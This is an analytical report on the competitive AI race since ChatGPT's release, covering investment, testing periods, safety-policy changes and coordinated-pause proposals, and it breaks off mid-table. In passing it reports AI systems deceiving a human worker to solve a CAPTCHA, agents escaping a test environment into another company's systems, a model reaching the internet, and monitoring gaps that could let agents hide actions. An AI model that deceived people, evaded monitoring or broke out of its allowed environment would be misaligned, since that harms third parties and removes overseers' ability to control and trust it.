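
Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023, in a paper that appears in *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024). They found that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. This supports the view that investors valued access to the technology, though the ban lasted only about a month and may also have made them expect stricter regulation.

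*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared company registrations in small areas of China that had many people with AI skills before ChatGPT's release with those in areas that had few. Registrations rose sharply where skills were stronger, and the paper attributed 6.0% of new companies nationally to this effect. Small companies accounted for all of the increase, while fewer large ones started up.

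Comparing areas removes the effect of any change that affected the whole country equally. But China lifted most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, and if cities with many AI specialists also recovered faster, the comparison can't fully remove the effect of that decision. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the release must have had its effect there largely through Chinese chatbots, unofficial access or the publicity. Still, the study suggests that the release encouraged people to start companies that used AI, most of which would never train a frontier model.

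### Old projects and new companies

Most of the companies that joined the race had begun working on language models, or paying for them, before ChatGPT.

| Company | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Invested $1bn in OpenAI in 2019; in talks about investing more by October 2022 | Announced a multiyear investment in January 2023, reportedly worth $10bn |
| Anthropic | Founded in 2021; had raised about $700m by April 2022 | Google's stake of about $300m became public in February 2023; Amazon promised up to $4bn in September and Google up to $2bn in October |
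| Meta | Gave researchers a large language model, OPT, in May 2022 | Released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023 and Llama 2 for commercial use in July |
| Baidu | Had developed its ERNIE models since 2019 | Presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the public in August |
| DeepSeek | Its parent, a hedge fund, had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips | Founded in July 2023; released its R1 model in January 2025 |
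| xAI | Did not exist | Elon Musk incorporated it in March 2023; released its chatbot, Grok, in November |
| Mistral | Did not exist | Founded in France in April 2023; raised €105m in June |

Microsoft said its investment would pay for supercomputers for OpenAI's research and bring OpenAI's models into its own products. It was already in talks for a larger stake in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot's success did not prompt its interest, though it may have raised the price.

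Amazon and Google each gained a large customer for their cloud services by investing in Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's own AI chips, and Amazon could offer Claude to its business customers. Amazon had no leading language model, so ChatGPT's success gave it a reason to find a partner. Google's first investment is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, since the *Financial Times* reported that Google and Anthropic had agreed on it in late 2022.

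Meta said it released LLaMA so that researchers without large computers could study such models, much the same reason it had given for releasing OPT. LLaMA's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked online within about a week. In July 2023, Meta changed course and let most businesses use Llama 2 free of charge. Meta's decision spread capable models much more widely than OpenAI's had, because people could run and modify Llama on their own computers and Meta could not take it back.

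When Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented Ernie Bot, he admitted that it was not perfect and said the company was launching it because the market demanded it. Similarly, ChatGPT's release made it urgent for Google to turn a long-running project into a product.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was motivated mainly by curiosity about general intelligence. His hedge fund had bought its chips before ChatGPT's release, so he might have started an AI laboratory anyway. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to Stanford HAI. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than its American competitors, but its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. This is further evidence that capability does not always rise in proportion to investment.

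Musk started xAI after ChatGPT's release. He had fallen out with OpenAI and said he wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered politically biased. He also announced that xAI would try to understand the universe. Mistral's founders, who also started their company after the release, came from DeepMind and Meta, where two of them had worked on LLaMA. They promised a European company with openly available models. ChatGPT probably made it much easier for them to leave and raise money, but they brought expertise that the older laboratories had already built up.

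### Borrowed money

Technology companies at first paid for most of the new data centres out of their profits, but they now also borrow heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies' bond issuance for AI to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts the companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, promised purchases and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

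In November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, so problems at one company quickly affect the other. The Bank warned that stress in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to others, but credited AI investment with supporting global growth.

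The commitments also make it costly to slow down. In 2025, OpenAI signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, beginning in 2027. It will need much more revenue or new investment to pay for that, even if it slows its research. A financial crisis, however, could slow development by leaving companies without money for larger training runs. Lenders and investors now have more influence over the pace of AI than they did when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

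### How the lead changed hands

For about a year after March 2023, GPT-4 was the model that other companies tried to match. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus caught up with it in March 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since overtaken one another repeatedly.

OpenAI declared its own code red on 1 December 2025, three years and a day after ChatGPT's release. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, which did better than OpenAI's models on many tests. Altman told staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. He postponed work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the code red.

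The two emergencies had different causes. In 2022, Google feared that ChatGPT, a new kind of product, threatened its main business. In 2025, OpenAI already had by far the most popular chatbot, with hundreds of millions of users, but felt it had to respond within days to a competitor's better model.

The code red did not restore OpenAI's lead for long. In August 2026, Altman admitted to *TIME* that the company had fallen behind where it wanted to be in products and basic model training, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of the magazine's report. ChatGPT's rapid growth had led OpenAI to neglect programmers and businesses, many of whom chose Anthropic's Claude Code. The same report put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, OpenAI's at about $40 billion, and the number of monthly users of Google's Gemini at more than a billion.

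OpenAI kept a huge audience, but the company that held its chatbot back in 2022 now earns more. This counts against the argument Schillace made at Microsoft that being first wins in the long term.

Anthropic has used the revenue to buy computing power. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the data centre that Musk's company built to catch up with its competitors.

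In November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI developer to sell shares on the stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the general ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and, close behind, Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

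OpenAI's models remain among the best and cost less than competitors' models for some tasks, but its finances look weaker. 爱范儿 reported that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and has not raised the $20 billion it is seeking from investors. Sales have been sluggish since September, according to a *Guardian* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

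OpenAI has postponed its own share sale until 2027. Altman said the company wanted to deal with growing safety concerns while it was still private, so that it could make decisions that might not suit shareholders. In December, its executives told staff to treat revenue growth as their "North Star", according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026).

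## How competition changed safety testing, and attempts to slow down

Competition puts particular pressure on safety testing because an AI company can choose to test a model for two weeks instead of two months, but can do little to speed up the delivery of chips. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described this pressure with a simple mathematical model nine years before ChatGPT's release.

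### A model of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

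A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, *µ*, the more ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner if *µ* is 10 but often does if *µ* is 2.

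Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. Take two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both take full precautions and each wins half the time. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but it would then cause a disaster in a tenth of the races it won, and that expected loss would roughly cancel the gain. In general, the teams settle on a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety. Here the formula gives exactly 1, so the risk of disaster is zero.

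If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which in this example is *x*/2. A team with capability 2 still takes full precautions, but a team with capability 1 accepts a 50% chance of disaster because it would probably lose otherwise. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is one in three.

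If the teams know each other's capabilities too, the leader's safety level equals its lead, Δ, divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team could overtake it by giving up nearly all its own precautions. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

Adding teams to this example makes it more dangerous:

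| Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages come from invented settings and are not forecasts. The pattern also has exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the risk if ability matters far more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Less enmity always reduces the risk. Halving it in the two-team example cuts the risk from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% when they also know each other's.

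Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to the first case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. ChatGPT made one approach look much more promising than the rest. It also led companies to release models they had kept private, which let competitors try them and compare scores. OpenAI's haste in November 2022, a small example of the effect, began with a rumour about what Anthropic had built.

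The number of serious competitors grew too, with newcomers such as xAI and Mistral. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it concluded that the model's most likely effect on international stability would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

Two changes since 2022 would tend to reduce the risk in the model. Google became more secretive about its research, and training a leading AI system became so expensive that a company without enough chips can't make up for the shortage by skipping tests. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have plenty of chips and have repeatedly overtaken one another, so a few weeks can still determine which of them is ahead.

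The model also leaves out customers. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that AI systems need to be somewhat safe to work in the real world, and another participant suggested adding a government regulator. Investors sold Google shares after Bard made an error about a telescope. But customers can only react to faults they notice, and few could tell whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon.

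Real races also rarely end with one winner. Coming second in AI has been worth many billions of dollars, which should make companies less desperate than teams with *e* = 1. But each team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, while real developers have to find out by testing. A company that cuts its tests short therefore also knows less about the risk it is taking.

### Testing periods since GPT-4

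OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 says the company spent six months on safety work before launch, though another version of the card says eight. OpenAI also wrote that it had been refining the model and its launch plans since early August 2022, about seven months before launch.

Much of that time went into changing the model rather than testing it. By launch, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. OpenAI also gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The model could not. In one exercise, however, it persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The center did not get to test the final version, which was better at solving problems.

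Later reports describe much shorter testing periods. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's testing for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

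| Release | Reported period | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | About two weeks | From the order to launch to the release, using a model already available to developers |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six to eight months | Safety research, outside testing and retraining |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Access before release |
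| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 27 days | From OpenAI's finding that it might have critical hacking abilities to the release |

The periods measure different things. GPT-4's includes months of retraining, whereas the figures for GPT-4o and o3 cover only the last stage. The 27 days for Astra are a minimum, because OpenAI must have tested it before reaching its finding on 7 August 2026. Even so, the tester's remark about GPT-4 suggests that a week is too short to find some dangerous abilities, regardless of what else the developer did beforehand.

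OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Companies also release models more often than in 2023, and under iterative deployment a small improvement on a well-tested model should need less testing than a new model. This is a fair defence of a short test for GPT-4o, which was not much more capable than GPT-4, but a weaker one for o3, which belonged to a newer type of model trained to reason at length before answering.

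Testing has also become harder. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Given his position, he has little reason to exaggerate the problem. If he is right, developers need more testing time than they did in 2023 to be equally confident in a model.

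### Cuts to responsible-AI teams

Around the time the race began, several technology companies reduced the teams that checked their AI for bias and other harms. In March 2023, Amazon's streaming service Twitch cut its ethical AI staff and Microsoft eliminated what remained of its Ethics and Society team. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

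ChatGPT can explain only part of this. Meta had already disbanded another such group, Responsible Innovation, in September 2022, and Twitter had dismissed its AI ethics team in early November, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Technology companies were also cutting all kinds of staff after overhiring during the pandemic. Microsoft announced 10,000 job losses in January 2023 and Google 12,000. Meta's November 2023 decision has the clearest connection to the race, because the company kept the staff but gave them different work.

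In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. The company was growing quickly, so the closure was not part of a general round of layoffs. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, who had helped to test ChatGPT, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

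More people left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed four recent departures, including those of Johannes Heidecke, who was head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who in 2022 had considered the risk of releasing ChatGPT acceptable. People leave companies for many reasons, so the list is weaker evidence than Leike's explanation.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

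Both OpenAI and Anthropic have safety policies that take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

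Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision from October 2024. If another company passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the existing risk. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safety measures fell short. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that such commitments made little sense for one company while competitors raced ahead.

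The argument has some force. If anyone can already download a model that helps to build a weapon, a second company prevents little harm by restricting access to its own. But the clauses can also set off the process that Armstrong and colleagues described, in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others until all have very little left. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment may slow this process by exposing the company to criticism, but the announcement could also show competitors that they are free to do the same.

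In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of when this would apply. The company has not publicly invoked the promise, although Anthropic's leaders have said for some time that they expect very powerful AI within a few years. OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough.

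### More disclosure and restricted releases

In some respects, companies have become more careful since 2022. Leading developers now usually release a system card with each important model. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its safeguards.

Some of these documents came out only after a model's release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) almost three months later. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available several weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The GPT-4o card did state clear limits. OpenAI rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and it could not release a model that still rated above medium after safeguards, or continue developing one that rated critical.

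Outside evaluators have also gained more access. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several security holes, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. AI agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the holes that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

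Developers have also begun to withhold their most capable models from the general public. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organizations. The model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a summary of a *TIME* article, gives Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind as examples.

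Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is good evidence that a company can resist selling a valuable product during a race. Anthropic gave up revenue while preparing to sell shares, although it gained publicity and the goodwill of the organizations it gave access. It limited who could use the model but kept developing stronger ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a longer testing period before release would not have prevented the breach.

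### The pause letter of March 2023

Eight days after GPT-4's launch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

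No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said the following month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI may therefore have met part of the letter's demand without changing its plans. Musk, who had signed the letter, had just started xAI.

The letter is weak evidence that companies cannot stop, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not agreed that they should. It also gave them no way to check on one another. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI later in 2023, proposed one. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety standards.

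The proposal cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Pausing is much harder than supporting a pause in a survey, and companies that agree with each other to hold back products may also break competition law.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026, the companies' own leaders were asking for a way to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a mechanism for a globally coordinated pause. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

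In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Four days after Anthropic's call, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, proposed an international organization that could slow development when necessary, because commercial and national incentives were "hard to escape". The post also described a plan to automate a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

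On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace the development of automated AI.

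They were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later. According to the statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In the race model, however, a team that knows it has a large enough lead takes full precautions, because its competitors can't catch up by abandoning theirs. The pressure to cut precautions is greatest when the leaders are close together, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026. The signers were probably right that slowing down alone would put a company at a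 disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage depends on the company's lead.

Signing required very little of the companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and nothing in the request would have delayed a product. Still, it is unlikely that so many employees of competing companies would have signed it in 2023. The statement also makes it harder for their employers to argue later that no slowdown could ever be needed.

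### What OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI did slow some of its work that summer without waiting for the others. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on 8 August that the company had paused some work on Astra, an upcoming model much better at hacking than its predecessors, and delayed its wider release.

Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave details. The company had several things on hold for different lengths of time, and it paused training again after another incident in September:

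| What OpenAI paused | For how long |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | From the July break-in until OpenAI had approved each job |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Many jobs involving Astra | Until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems; still paused on 18 August |
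| Training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access in September | 11 days, until 1 October |

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports the length of the September pause. It is unclear whether the training that resumed in October included the large run held back in August.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on its products throughout August. It used the time to isolate its test environments from the internet and to extend its monitoring to more training runs. If the monitoring finds a likely serious violation, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. This is an ongoing requirement that competitors with less monitoring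 would not face.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the critical level, so the pause was partly a test of whether it would keep that commitment. It did so only in part, since some Astra training continued on systems that met the new security standard. On 18 August, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework.

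Anthropic did not join in. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios observed that the companies had swapped their usual roles and neither was stopping. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing requires only that laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not that they delay for a fixed period.

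OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. On 8 September, it revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI may have trained that model before the pause, but it was evidently still among the leading AI developers afterward.

A company in a race can therefore stop some of its work alone, at least for a couple of weeks. OpenAI had strong reasons to do so, because its agents had broken into other companies' systems and it needed to prevent that from happening again. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The race model also leaves out the pressure that researchers can put on a company when they can easily find another job. None of this shows that OpenAI would have stopped for six months while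 Anthropic carried on.

In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but he thought no laboratory was safe enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards. Yet OpenAI was concentrating on AI that improves itself, because "we believe it is the only way to remain at the frontier". Pachocki stressed that he was not saying AI developers collectively should greatly accelerate such research. His strongest argument for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI.

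Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, rejected that compromise and resigned from Anthropic two days later. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that the company did not yet have a plan to make AI safe if it is far more capable than people, but he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

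Lawmakers were also pressing the companies to act together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws argued that coordinating the pace of AI development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's proposals

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

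The heads of three competing companies had now endorsed a slowdown. Of the three, only Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023. But their public agreement was not binding. OpenAI's September pause began about a week later, and its immediate cause was a research model that had reached the internet.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown might help the leader stay ahead. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. The race model supports part of this suspicion, since a leader can more easily be cautious than a company trying to catch up. It also suggests that the leader's caution is worth having, whatever its motives.

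In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

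Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit. His objection is reasonable for audits and risk assessments, which a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can pay for more easily than a start-up. It fits the waiting period less well. The first company to build a much stronger model could easily have been Anthropic in late 2026, and it would have had to wait while its competitors tried to catch up.

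Large AI companies have also opposed rules of this kind. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If companies were willing to stop as long as their competitors did too, they should have welcomed rules that applied to all of them, although OpenAI could hold that position and still prefer one national law to several state laws.

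National rules would still leave competition between countries. According to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. In the race model's terms, Bessent was treating enmity as close to 1, the level at which teams consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster and take the greatest risks.

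## How much time the release gained and how much it cost

If ChatGPT's release warned the public and governments *a* weeks early and brought powerful AI *b* weeks closer, it changed the time they had to adjust by *a* − *b* weeks. Nobody can measure *a* or *b*, because both depend on what would have happened had OpenAI not released ChatGPT when it did. But two people close to the field argued publicly about *b* within two months of the release, and OpenAI's schedule for GPT-4 suggests a value for *a*. Combining these figures gives a range from a gain of about three months to a loss of about a week.

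### What $10 billion of investment would do

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In January 2023, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) against critics who thought it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, objected in the comments before either Google or Microsoft had announced its chatbot. He thought ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF. He argued that ChatGPT had done as much to speed up AI as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

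Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023. He thought such totals varied by about 50% from year to year, and that roughly half of the variation depended on how well AI products did. By his estimate, then, $50–125 billion of investment depended on the success of AI products. ChatGPT would account for $10 billion if it was responsible for 8–20% of that, a share he considered reasonable for by far the most successful AI product to date.

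Christiano thought $10 billion was much too high. Many other things had also affected investment, such as GPT-3, the transformer and Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI, and if each were credited with $10 billion, the total would be far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. He also thought that even without ChatGPT, people would soon have found out how good language models were. He argued that it made more sense to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He still said it was reasonable to think of the release as "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

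He later pointed out a flaw in his first objection. Independent causes add up in variance, the square of the typical deviation, rather than in dollars. If investment typically deviates by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each could together produce that deviation, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Christiano and Habryka then estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of Habryka's total, an increase Christiano was probably willing to accept. He guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he put the release's effect at 1–4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He guessed that the $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT would speed up AGI about three to five times as much as other AI investment, because a good part of it would go directly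 into building AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

A rough calculation shows why a few per cent more investment buys so little time. Suppose that progress depends only on computing power, and that the computing power used for the leading models grows fourfold a year, about as fast as it has grown since GPT-3. Permanently increasing it by a fraction *r* then brings every later level forward by

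ln(1 + *r*) / ln 4 years.

An extra 2% gives five days and an extra 5% gives thirteen, close to Christiano's one or two weeks. Multiplying the $10 billion by three to five, as Habryka did, raises *r* to between 6% and 25% and the result to between two and eight weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate has to come from the small chance of a much worse race and from further investment that the first $10 billion attracts.

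The formula also helps with an objection in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture argued that progress grows roughly exponentially, so even a slight early increase can bring catastrophe "significantly earlier". On an exponential curve, however, a 5% increase today is still a 5% increase ten years later. The absolute gap in capability widens, but every later milestone still arrives the same thirteen days early. Conjecture's conclusion holds only if the early increase attracts more and more extra investment, which is possible but does not follow from exponential growth.

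Conjecture's other reply to Christiano was stronger. Conjecture wrote that people who say somebody else would soon have done the same work are assuming an efficient market, but few researchers were working at the frontier before ChatGPT. If everyone in the field excused small accelerations this way, the total could be large.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% in February 2023, after Reuters reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users. If that increase also applies to his estimate in weeks, it rises from 8–16 weeks to 12–24. But the 100 million figure was an estimate by SimilarWeb and was probably much too high.

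### If GPT-4 had been the wake-up

Christiano thought GPT-4's release would probably have corrected the public's view of language models if ChatGPT had not. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT, so *a* would be about 15 weeks. Neither Christiano nor Habryka did the illustrative calculation that follows.

If *b* is 1–4 weeks, as Christiano estimates, ChatGPT's release gained 11–14 weeks of adjustment time. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks gives a range from a seven-week gain to a one-week loss, and his revised estimate gives a range from a three-week gain to a nine-week loss. The net gain is zero when *a* equals *b*, and the table shows the result for other values of each.

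| What would have alerted the public instead | *a* | *b* = 1 | *b* = 4 | *b* = 8 | *b* = 16 | *b* = 26 |
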